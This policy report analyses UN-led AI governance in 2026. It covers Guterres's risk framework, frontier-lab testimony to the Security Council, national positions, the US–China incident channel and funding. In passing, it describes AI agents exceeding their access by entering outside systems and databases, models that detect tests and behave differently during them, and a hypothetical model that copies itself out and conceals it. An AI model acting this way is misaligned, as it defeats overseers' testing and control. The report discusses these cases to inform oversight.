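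A limit on computing power would also share a weakness of the 1972 limit on missile launchers. Computing power is easy to count, as launchers were, but the danger comes from what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of chips, much as the superpowers fitted more warheads to the same number of missiles. Models could therefore become far more capable without breaching the limit. Measuring ability directly would avoid this, except that some models can detect a test and behave differently during it. A finished model is also a file, which a company or a thief can copy to another country without moving any hardware.

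The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* defends the nuclear precedent on the grounds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards included rivals as well as friends. It also mentions the less encouraging case of biological weapons, which countries banned in the 1970s without creating any inspectors. Negotiations to add verification collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Biology and AI pose a similar problem for inspectors. A laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors can't just count the equipment but have to judge what people are doing with it.

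Another difficulty is that Guterres would give governments only one year for his framework. The first limits on long-range missiles came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, and inspectors could not visit a base until fifteen years after that. His arms control example had also become less persuasive, because New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

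The comparison is a good argument for hotlines, warnings of accidents and regular contact between rivals, which need little trust. It is a much weaker argument that governments could verify a slowdown in AI, because the superpowers began by verifying limits on weapons that they could photograph from space.

### Four proposals to the Security Council

The day after Guterres's address, the Security Council heard from Bengio and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Bengio said the dangers were "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report. Their proposals were more specific than anything in Guterres's speech, and Xinhua's *UN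 meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes them in more detail.

All four wanted better reporting when AI systems go wrong. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could warn one another about new weaknesses. Amodei proposed notifying other countries of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue, whose company had been a victim that July, wanted the most disclosure. He suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

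They differed on who should see the information. Publishing complete traces would let researchers anywhere study an attack and prepare for the next one, but criminals might also learn how to repeat it, and customers' data might be exposed. Altman's secure channels would avoid these risks but would leave most of the world, including most independent researchers, dependent on what a small group decided to share. A compromise could be to send a quick confidential warning first and publish a fuller account once engineers have fixed the weakness, as software companies already do with many security flaws.

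Altman and Amodei held similar positions on standards. Altman called for common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do and assessing its risks, while Amodei wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control. Amodei also spoke most directly about verification, asking for systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. Guterres had made the same request in more general terms the day before.

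Amodei thought governments should begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This is politically sensible, since no government wants to defend such weapons in public. It would add little to the law, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop them by any means. A more useful agreement would also commit governments to making AI companies test their models for this danger and block requests for help, neither of which is in the convention.

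Altman offered the principle closest to a rule for slowing down. He said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. Given the Panel's July findings, a strict judge applying this test might reject the most autonomous systems that companies want to build. But the principle changes very little if each company judges its own systems. Altman also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", which suggests that he accepted a role for outside judges, at least in theory.

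Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Delangue worried more about what he called the "asymmetry of powerful AI", which could give attackers an edge over defenders, and a few companies and countries an edge over everyone else. He thought frightening stories from science fiction should not drive decisions, and that more open-source AI would spread both ability and control.

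This disagreement would affect any framework. Publishing models helps if the main danger is that a few companies have too much power. But if the main danger is that a model could act beyond human control or help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it makes the danger permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. The speakers' advice matched their commercial interests. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones and could meet expensive testing standards more easily than small competitors. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but a framework they helped to write would also need input from someone with no commercial stake in it.

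The executives could also have begun much of this without the Council. OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed the July incident without waiting for an international agreement. Companies need governments mainly for steps that could put them at a disadvantage, such as reporting something that competitors are keeping quiet about, or stopping when a rival may not.

### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

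At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop the framework within a year. The invited guests included the people who would have to supply most of the technical detail. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, so the Bridgetown Call to Action is an appeal and does not commit the governments that attended.

Risk management frameworks are common in business and engineering. An organisation lists what could go wrong, measures how likely and how serious each risk is, decides which risks it will accept, and makes specific people responsible for dealing with the rest. In 2023 the American standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework for AI, meant for single organisations that can each set their own limits. Guterres wants one that many countries share, so they would have to agree on at least some of the limits.

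His September speech contains the obvious building blocks for the framework: exchange of safety information, joint testing, common safeguards and independent oversight. Gill's assurance that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation makes the framework easier to accept, especially for governments that have no AI safety institute and would welcome a ready-made procedure. But the assurance is hard to reconcile with independent oversight. If every country can adapt the framework as it likes, an overseer has no common standard to judge them by.

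The deadline falls in November 2027, almost eleven months after Guterres leaves office. Governments will have two earlier occasions to work on the text, at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and during the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, which can begin that September. Both are awkward places to negotiate it because they cover only civilian AI, and several of the dangers that Guterres and the Council's guests described, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, are not confined to civilian uses. If governments keep the same limit for the framework, it could apply when a company sells a model to a hospital but not when the company sells the same model to an army.

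### What the framework would have to settle

Suppose a company testing a new model finds that the model can copy itself to outside computers and conceal the fact. Under a working framework, the company would report this to its government, which would warn other governments. Experts would test similar models elsewhere. If they confirmed the finding, all the leading developers would stop training models of that kind until someone found a remedy, and an overseer would confirm that they had stopped. Guterres has asked for most of these steps in some form, but he has not specified who would carry them out or on what terms.

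The first gap is the choice of overseer. The Scientific Panel has the expertise and a mandate from the Assembly, but it may not prescribe policy and has no right to company data. National safety institutes have closer contact with developers and could review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do, but they answer to governments that want their own companies to win. Private evaluators such as METR can be quick and technically strong, but they normally need a company's permission for access. A new agency could have its own inspectors and legal powers. The Advisory Body rejected that idea in 2024 but listed signs that might justify an agency later, and the events of summer 2026 give governments a reason to revisit that list.

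Governments would also have to choose what triggers a slowdown. A threshold of computing power is simple and known in advance, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less. A dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping from a test environment, is closer to what matters. However, it relies on tests that a capable model may detect, and developers have an interest in how examiners interpret a borderline result. Governments could also wait for an incident of a certain severity, which would be the hardest evidence to dispute but the most likely to come too late. A combination would probably work best, with computing power determining which models must be tested, the tests determining which of them developers must hold back, and a serious incident stopping work at once.

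A trigger for halting development also needs a rule for resuming it. Developers will not agree to stop if rivals or nervous governments can prolong the halt indefinitely, and the public would gain little from a halt that ended after a month with nothing fixed. Someone would have to define what evidence would justify resuming, which is hard because the Panel found that no reliable method of control yet exists.

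Checking compliance may be the most difficult part, because it depends on the other two. Inspectors cannot look for a violation until governments have defined one. Counting chips and monitoring electricity could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not a forbidden training run inside a declared one. An overseer would need logs, site visits and the right to question employees to detect such a run, and employees would need protection if they reported their own company. Governments can grant these rights in their own laws, but a framework that is neither a treaty nor regulation would not require them to. If they did not, the overseer would see only what companies chose to show.

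## How the United States, China and other governments answered

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the 2026 general debate, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But Guterres's framework depends mostly on the governments of the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI. President Trump came to New York and rejected international control of the technology. President Xi Jinping skipped the debate but met Trump in Washington that week, and they agreed to set up a way to warn each other about AI incidents.

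### The American case against central control

In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and that December it asked the Security Council to help set and enforce norms. In September 2025, after Trump had returned to office, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, Washington argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. Kratsios repeated this position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He said AI could not bring a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report.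 The same month, the United States voted against the list of Scientific Panel members.

The 2024 resolution was not binding and left regulation to each country, so Biden, like Trump, had not proposed a central authority. But he was willing to let the UN develop shared norms, which Trump's officials see as a first step towards control.

In his speech to the Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also announced that American government documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake.

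Trump and his officials have made three main arguments, about innovation, sovereignty and competition. Trump expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and said he would not stifle its growth (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). If he is right, even a short delay would do a lot of harm, because new medicines and higher incomes would arrive later, and the people who lost out would never know it. In the 2025 Council debate, the American speaker added that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, according to the United Nations. This is plausible, since a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. Strict rules could therefore entrench the handful of companies that Guterres thinks are already too powerful.

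The argument from sovereignty is that voters can remove a government that writes bad rules, but not an international body that does. A dictatorship's vote also counts as much as a democracy's in the General Assembly. A UN body that could inspect or stop AI developers would be worth taking over, and the American speaker warned that these tools might be used "for tyranny and conquest". Separate national rules also let countries learn from each other's mistakes, whereas a bad global rule would apply everywhere at once.

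Trump told the Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). If AI will decide which country is strongest, a government that accepts limits while its rival secretly ignores them could fall behind for good, and Guterres himself had said that isolated pauses were impossible to verify. On this view, the United States is safer keeping its lead than trusting an agreement.

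The sovereignty argument is strong against a world regulator, but Guterres had not asked for one in 2026, and Gill described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. Kratsios's answer, in his speech to the Council on 23 September, was that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had some reason to worry, since the UN had moved in three years from an expert group to a compact, a panel, a dialogue and a request for independent oversight. But governments had to agree to the compact, the panel and the dialogue, and the United States can refuse to join a framework.

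The argument from competition assumes that the winner will control the system it builds. OpenAI could not reliably control its own agents during the summer of 2026, and if that problem persists in much more capable systems, being first may not be worth much. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio told the Council the race was "not a law of nature" and that companies could slow down if they chose. This answers the companies better than it answers Trump, who cannot make that choice for Chinese developers.

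Trump's weakest argument was his comparison with climate change. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), he said the people warning about AI were "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. A failed climate prediction would be weak evidence about AI, and some of the AI warnings came from the executives building it. Trump did concede that "we have to be careful" and said the United States would watch the technology closely.

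### What China supports

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026). That October Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. It supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework and testing AI systems according to their level of risk. Under its principles, every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its political system, and companies that sell AI abroad should respect the buyer's sovereignty and laws. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back, a clear reference to American limits on chip sales.

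These principles suit China. Developing countries are a majority in the General Assembly, and many of them want affordable technology more than rules. Respect for each country's laws also protects China's censorship and surveillance from outside criticism. The initiative goes beyond a complaint about chips, because China already regulates AI at home. It has rules on algorithms and training data and requires companies to label AI-generated content, while Trump argues that the United States needs no new laws specific to AI, according to a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu.

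In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation. A year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, as Tanner and colleagues report. No Western countries and few African ones signed. Experts at the July discussion thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had done more to build other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

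An incident that summer supports their view of the models. Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. An open model is useful to a government or company that can't afford a closed one or fears losing access to it. But the experts also noticed that commercial pressure was making Chinese companies less open, so countries can't count on getting the best Chinese models for free.

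### Guterres in Shanghai

Guterres endorsed much of this when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In his speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), he called Xi's initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and WAICO "its natural development". He said China's open-source strategy was an enormous global success and held up its renewable energy requirements for data centres as an example to other governments. China was also one of more than 20 countries that had nominated centres for the UN's planned AI capacity network.

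Guterres's three priorities were capacity, safety and sustainability. On safety, he wanted common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility, and human control over every life-and-death decision. He also said that no handful of countries or companies could govern AI, which applies to China as much as to the United States.

In his general debate speeches Guterres had warned about surveillance in 2023 and social control in 2025, but in Shanghai he mentioned neither. He gave human rights one short sentence and did not repeat his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The omissions reflect the conflict Annan described between keeping a powerful government's confidence and criticising it in public. Guterres had good reason to be tactful, because the American government had rejected UN governance of AI and he needed to keep China's support. However, he did not need to endorse WAICO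 so warmly before it had done anything. It may help the UN's capacity work, or draw countries and money away from it.

China's support for the UN also has limits. The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory, so China can back both without opening its laboratories to inspection. Before the general debate, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither China nor the United States signed the appeal. At the Security Council on 23 September, China called for shared global governance of AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China accepts common principles, help for poorer countries and talks at the UN, but it has been much less forthcoming about outside checks on its own developers.

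### Why Russia wants talks between governments only

Russia's position on AI resembles its position on the internet. It wants each government to decide how its citizens use the technology, and only governments to negotiate the international rules. It tried to write both ideas into the Pact for the Future in 2024, and its complaint at the Global Dialogue about restricted access to technology fits this view.

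Two concerns seem to explain this. Russia depends on imported technology and is under Western sanctions, so a foreign supplier can cut it off. A widely used foreign model could also give Russians information or political opinions that their government wants to suppress. National control would in principle address both concerns, but a country with too few advanced chips cannot build a leading model. If only governments took part in talks, American companies and most of the civil society groups that criticise Russia would be excluded.

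One version of the demand is defensible, since companies answer to shareholders and nobody elected the civil society groups that attend UN meetings. Altman conceded part of this when he told the Council that governments accountable to their people should shape the most important decisions. But Russia's version would also exclude the engineers who know how the systems fail and the people governments harm with them. Without these outsiders, the Scientific Panel would have had little evidence for its brief on OpenAI's agents.

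Russia also makes an argument about inequality that many developing countries would agree with, whatever they think of its views on sovereignty. In the Council's 2025 debate, the Russian delegate said that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 but threatened nearly 40 percent of jobs, and that rich countries would gain most.

### What other governments wanted

France put AI on the Council's agenda in September 2026, when it held the presidency. It argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that they could use for harm. In the Assembly, President Emmanuel Macron said that every region should have its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses. He also wanted cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity, much of which lies outside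 the UN's civilian AI bodies. At the same time, he said France intends to compete to build frontier models.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, held the view closest to Guterres's on corporate power. He accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that failing to regulate big technology companies and AI would be unforgivable.

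South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more concerned about who would benefit from AI. He announced a global AI hub that would bring international organisations, development banks, companies and universities together to work on problems such as health and food security. In the 2025 Council debate, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, had said that AI was about to flood politics and daily life and that the only way forward was "resilience".

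India's prime minister did not attend the 2026 debate. India's clearest contribution that year was the New Delhi summit. Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit and France had called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. India chose the name AI Impact Summit, which reflected its priorities. Safety remained a topic at these meetings, but each successive host gave more prominence to using AI.

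The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, has mainly asked for access and help building capacity. African speakers at the 2025 Council debate explained why. Algeria's foreign minister said Africa has 18 percent of the world's population but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. He refused to let the continent become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm that a few powerful countries and companies could do.

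These governments disagree about what to prioritize, but most of them want the UN involved. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt a framework without the United States, but it would have little effect on American companies.

### The US–China incident channel

*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Quartz (2026) reported that the two countries planned to hold their first official AI dialogue under Trump in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US side. On 20 September Bessent said Washington had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

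The proposal became an agreement within a week. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an AP report, describes a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of dialogue due in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short statements that both governments published. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference in names probably means little, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But the two sides will need a shared definition of an incident.

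On 10 November, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before anyone deploys them and how to keep humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to cooperate on both subjects. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

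Staffing could be a serious problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or negotiating about their risks. In China, ministries, security agencies and the army all have an interest in AI, but none has clear authority to assess frontier systems. A warning might therefore reach an official who doesn't understand it or can't order anyone to act. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, adds that China has published no clear agenda for the dialogue, so the United States has shaped much of it.

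Experts disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would limit China's AI development somewhat and place modest constraints on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the dialogue like arms control. The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments would agree on red lines. Triolo's idea is more realistic for now, because governments that have not yet settled their points of contact are unlikely to agree soon on which models to stop.

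Even so, the channel is the clearest sign that a government hostile to UN governance may accept part of what Guterres asked for. Bessent announced the American proposal two days before Guterres's speech, and the talks had been in preparation for months, so the speech probably did not cause the channel. The channel also suits Trump's view of sovereignty, because each government keeps full control over its own companies.

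### Other arrangements outside the UN

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites AI developers to give the US government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, and its framework does not specify what officials should do with most of that access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has separate agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

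These arrangements could produce better evidence than the Scientific Panel can obtain from published research. They help other countries much less, because the process for deciding which models the order covers is classified and a company can decline to take part. The American government also intervened more forcefully when it saw a need, holding up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 that summer. Some partner countries wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Trump evidently objects less to government control of AI than to control by anyone outside his government.

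The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. The group had 24 signatories by June 2026. At its summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement in favour of AI-led growth. Experts at the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO could split AI governance into two camps, much as Guterres had warned since 2019.

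The membership of these groups suggests that countries do not feel they must choose between them and the UN. Costa Rica helped lead the negotiations that created the Scientific Panel, and El Salvador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, yet both joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The groups do compete with the UN for money and ministers' time, but neither can replace a forum where every country may speak, because Pax Silica is mostly about supply chains and WAICO has not yet shown what it will do.

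The national AI summits have been more useful to the UN, because the Scientific Panel could draw on the International AI Safety Report that came out of them. But the next host can choose a different focus, and nobody has to check whether participants kept their promises from the last summit.

One expert at the July discussion thought the UN could most plausibly act as a "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating such efforts without creating new frameworks. That would require governments to tell the UN what they learn, and neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to share warnings from their channel. Governments already need such warnings. On 23 September, while the Security Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database in June. As a close American ally, Australia might hear of the next such incident directly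 from Washington. Most countries have no such relationship with either AI power and might not be told.

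## Paying for the work and handing it on

Countries that can't expect a direct warning from Washington or Beijing will depend more on the UN's own AI bodies, which have little secure funding. The United States is responsible for 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any member. Much of the UN's other work relies on voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies, which usually specify what their money is for.

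### Who pays for the new bodies

The Scientific Panel has outside donors, and the UN bodies that lend it staff presumably pay part of the cost. If the donors withdrew, the members could still meet online, but they would have less help searching the literature and checking drafts.

The Global Dialogue has to rely on borrowed staff and on donations to fund travel for delegates from poorer countries. The 2027 session in New York should cost those countries less, because nearly every member state already has diplomats there.

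Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies grew out of the technology envoy's donor-funded office and now has more to do. Besides supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, it is responsible for finding ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries, according to the United Nations page *Objective 5.9*, which tracks one of the promises in the Global Digital Compact.

All this depends on an organisation that is short of money. AP reports that funding cuts by the Trump administration have hit the UN hard. CNA's *Candidates for UN's top job urge its renewal and bolstering human rights* (2026) reports that the UN was in a severe financial crisis in June 2026 because major humanitarian donors had reduced their contributions. These cuts mainly affect food, shelter and refugee work, but they leave every agency with fewer people to lend to a new project.

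The regular budget has shrunk as well. In March 2025 Guterres started a savings and reform programme called UN80, named for the organisation's 80th anniversary. He proposed cutting the 2026 regular budget by about 15 percent and abolishing almost a fifth of the posts it pays for. The Assembly made a smaller cut, approving about $3.45 billion. When governments tell the Dialogue to manage with existing resources, they are therefore offering it a share of a shrinking budget. The UN also receives the approved money only when members pay their dues, and it leaves posts empty when it can't afford to fill them.

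In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, when Guterres also leaves office. UNESCO would lose American money while it was helping to prepare the second Dialogue.

### A network of training centres

Governments left the Advisory Body's proposed network of AI centres out of the compact, but Guterres revived the idea in July 2025. In his report to the Assembly on paying for AI in poorer countries, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), he invited governments to set up centres and offer them to a network that the UN would support. Universities, companies and states could use the network to share training, computing power and data.

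More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026, a good response to an invitation that came with no funding. The low cost probably helped, since a government can nominate an institute it already runs, keep control of it and gain some prestige. The network will be worth more to poorer countries if the centres take in outsiders and teach them to use more than the host's own technology, but a nomination does not guarantee either.

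Guterres also suggested a service to match donated help with countries that want it. A company might offer free computing time or courses in return for access to new markets and skilled people. Such help can be useful, but a ministry that builds its systems on one company's free credits may find it expensive to switch providers when the credits run out.

The evidence that training works is weak. In his report, Guterres cited a German programme for policymakers in which more than 87 percent of graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Individual officials can hardly have implemented national strategies themselves, and he gave no comparison with countries that sent nobody to the programme.

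### What the Global Fund for AI would do

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. Those at tier 0, "AI nascent", have few experts, little usable data, weak internet connections and unreliable electricity. Most of them have no national AI strategy, or have one with no plan to carry it out. Private investors stay away because the returns are too low. At tier 4, "AI developers", countries train large models of their own.

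The proposed fund would mainly serve countries in tier 0. Guterres thought an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could lift a group of them to tier 1 in two to four years. By then, each country should have a national strategy, basic computing in its universities or government institutions, and first trials of AI in fields such as health, education and farming.

A committee of donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would run the fund. Independent specialists would assess proposals, and the public could see who had contributed and what the committee decided. The fund could also close once it had reached its goals, which is a sensible precaution because temporary funds tend to continue longer than planned.

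Guterres also had to explain why the UN needs another fund. An African AI summit in 2025 had resolved to raise $60 billion, twenty times his upper figure. He answered that many such funds were announced without a clear source of money, and that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing even if the African fund covered all of Africa. Existing UN funds had trouble raising money from companies, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay governments directly. The points about coverage are fair, but a new fund would face the same reluctant donors.

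### Three billion dollars against half a trillion

In February 2026 Guterres chose the top of his range, telling the New Delhi summit, "Our target is $3 billion." He said this was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News. That is true only of a company with revenue above $300 billion, which few companies have. The first draft of the compact had proposed $100 million for the fund's launch, and governments had removed even that.

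In Geneva that July, Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. If the private figure was $500 billion, the fund's $3 billion target equals 0.6 percent of it, or a little over two days of investment. Spread over four years, the fund would spend $750 million a year, or 0.15 percent of that year's private investment.

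The comparison shows that the world could afford the fund, but not that anyone will pay for it. Companies build data centres because they hope to earn the money back, whereas donors to the fund would not be repaid. The UN's regular budget is a better measure of how much Guterres was asking for. His target was almost as large as the 2026 budget, which all 193 members had agreed on after months of argument about savings.

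The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the money were divided equally among them, each would receive about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year for four years. That is too little to train a frontier model, but it could pay for training officials and teachers, renting computing time, collecting data in local languages and adapting existing open models.

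Countries could get more for their money by sharing. Xinhua reports that participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing. A small island that bought its own chips might leave them idle for much of the year, a problem ten islands could avoid by sharing a pool. Testing is another good use of a limited budget. In a brief published the day before the summit, the Scientific Panel pointed to the value of countries testing AI in their own languages to find where it fails or is unsafe, allAfrica reports.

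There is a serious case for spending the money on something else. Guterres said in Shanghai that a third of humanity is still offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). A clinic without reliable electricity needs power before it needs an AI system to read scans, and at a time of deep cuts to humanitarian aid, any dollar spent on AI could clearly go to aid instead. Guterres replied that cutting AI investment now would be short-sighted, because the technology will shape economies for decades. His argument is stronger for skills and data, which keep their value and don't require a large data centre, than for computers, which age quickly and would depend on the same unreliable power.

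### How to raise the money

Governments and philanthropists would supply most of the fund's money, but Guterres knew that many had tight budgets, so he suggested other sources and ways to make donations go further.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction contributions | Large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions | Companies can refuse or stop |
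| AI development bonds | Donors promise payments over many years, and investors lend against those promises now | Donors must bind themselves for a decade or more |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel a country's debt if it spends the same amount on AI | The country still has to find the money |
| Loans alongside grants | Development banks lend to projects that the fund also supports | Poor countries take on more debt |
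| Payment by results | The fund pays when a country reaches an agreed target | Countries with no money may be unable to start |

Because the transaction contribution is such a small percentage, companies would have to apply it to $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion at the top rate, or $30 trillion at the bottom rate. Guterres's precedent was a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a health agency. That is roughly $130 million a year, and at the same pace the AI fund would need more than 20 years to reach its target. Passengers also have to pay the airline charge where governments impose it, while technology companies would contribute voluntarily.

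Bonds could deliver the money sooner. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years of using bonds. Donors backed the bonds with legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. Guterres thought bonds would suit data centres, but the chips inside would be out of date long before the last payment, and donors might end up paying for scrapped machines.

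Guterres borrowed the idea of payment by results from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. In an average year, it pays out nearly as much as the total he wanted for AI. The Global Fund can measure success by patients treated and deaths avoided, but a government can meet an AI target by writing a strategy that nobody uses.

### A report, then more consultations

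In the compact, governments asked only for financing options. The UN marks that promise as completed because Guterres submitted his report. In September 2025 he said that he would soon begin consulting governments and possible donors about setting up a fund, according to the UN's text of his speech. He called for the fund in New Delhi five months later, "encouraged by the General Assembly", in the words of United Nations in India, but that encouragement did not itself create a fund.

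Guterres told the Geneva meeting in July 2026 that he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations. On 23 November, UN News still described the fund as one he "has proposed". The Bridgetown summit that day ended with a call for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's account of the summit mentions no pledge to the fund. His successor would therefore have to find the first donors while the UN is asking the same governments to pay for much else.

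### What continues after 31 December

These are the main dates after Guterres leaves office:

- 1 January 2027: The next Secretary-General's term should begin.
- 3–4 May 2027: The second Global Dialogue meets in New York, where the Scientific Panel's co-chairs are to present its yearly report.
- September 2027: The Assembly's 82nd session opens. During it, governments review the compact and can decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.
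- November 2027: Guterres's deadline for the risk management framework passes.
- End of 2028: The expert group on autonomous weapons should have finished its draft instrument.
- 11 February 2029: The current Panel members' terms end.

The Panel and the Dialogue should be able to continue through a change of Secretary-General, or even a vacancy, because the Panel's members and the Dialogue's next co-chairs are already in place. A new Secretary-General may replace Gill as technology envoy, which would disrupt both secretariats for a while but would not change their mandates.

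The framework is more vulnerable because no resolution requires anyone to work on it. On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that governments must use the Dialogue and the Panel to build cooperation, including work towards the framework, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His successor can repeat that appeal or drop it.

Even the one-year deadline in the headline of The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) leaves governments some room. At Bridgetown, Guterres also described the summit's call as one for member states to "begin discussions", which they could satisfy with a single meeting.

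### The search for a successor

The Security Council held its tenth straw poll on 30 November and again failed to agree. In these polls the 15 members secretly mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or no opinion, and red ballots show how many "discourage" votes come from the five permanent members. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto to win the Council's recommendation.

Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who leads the UN trade body UNCTAD, had enough encouragements, with 11, but two permanent members discouraged her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had only one discouragement from a permanent member, down from three ten days earlier, but her eight encouragements were one too few. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana also had eight, with two permanent members against her. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, head of the IAEA, had seven, with three against.

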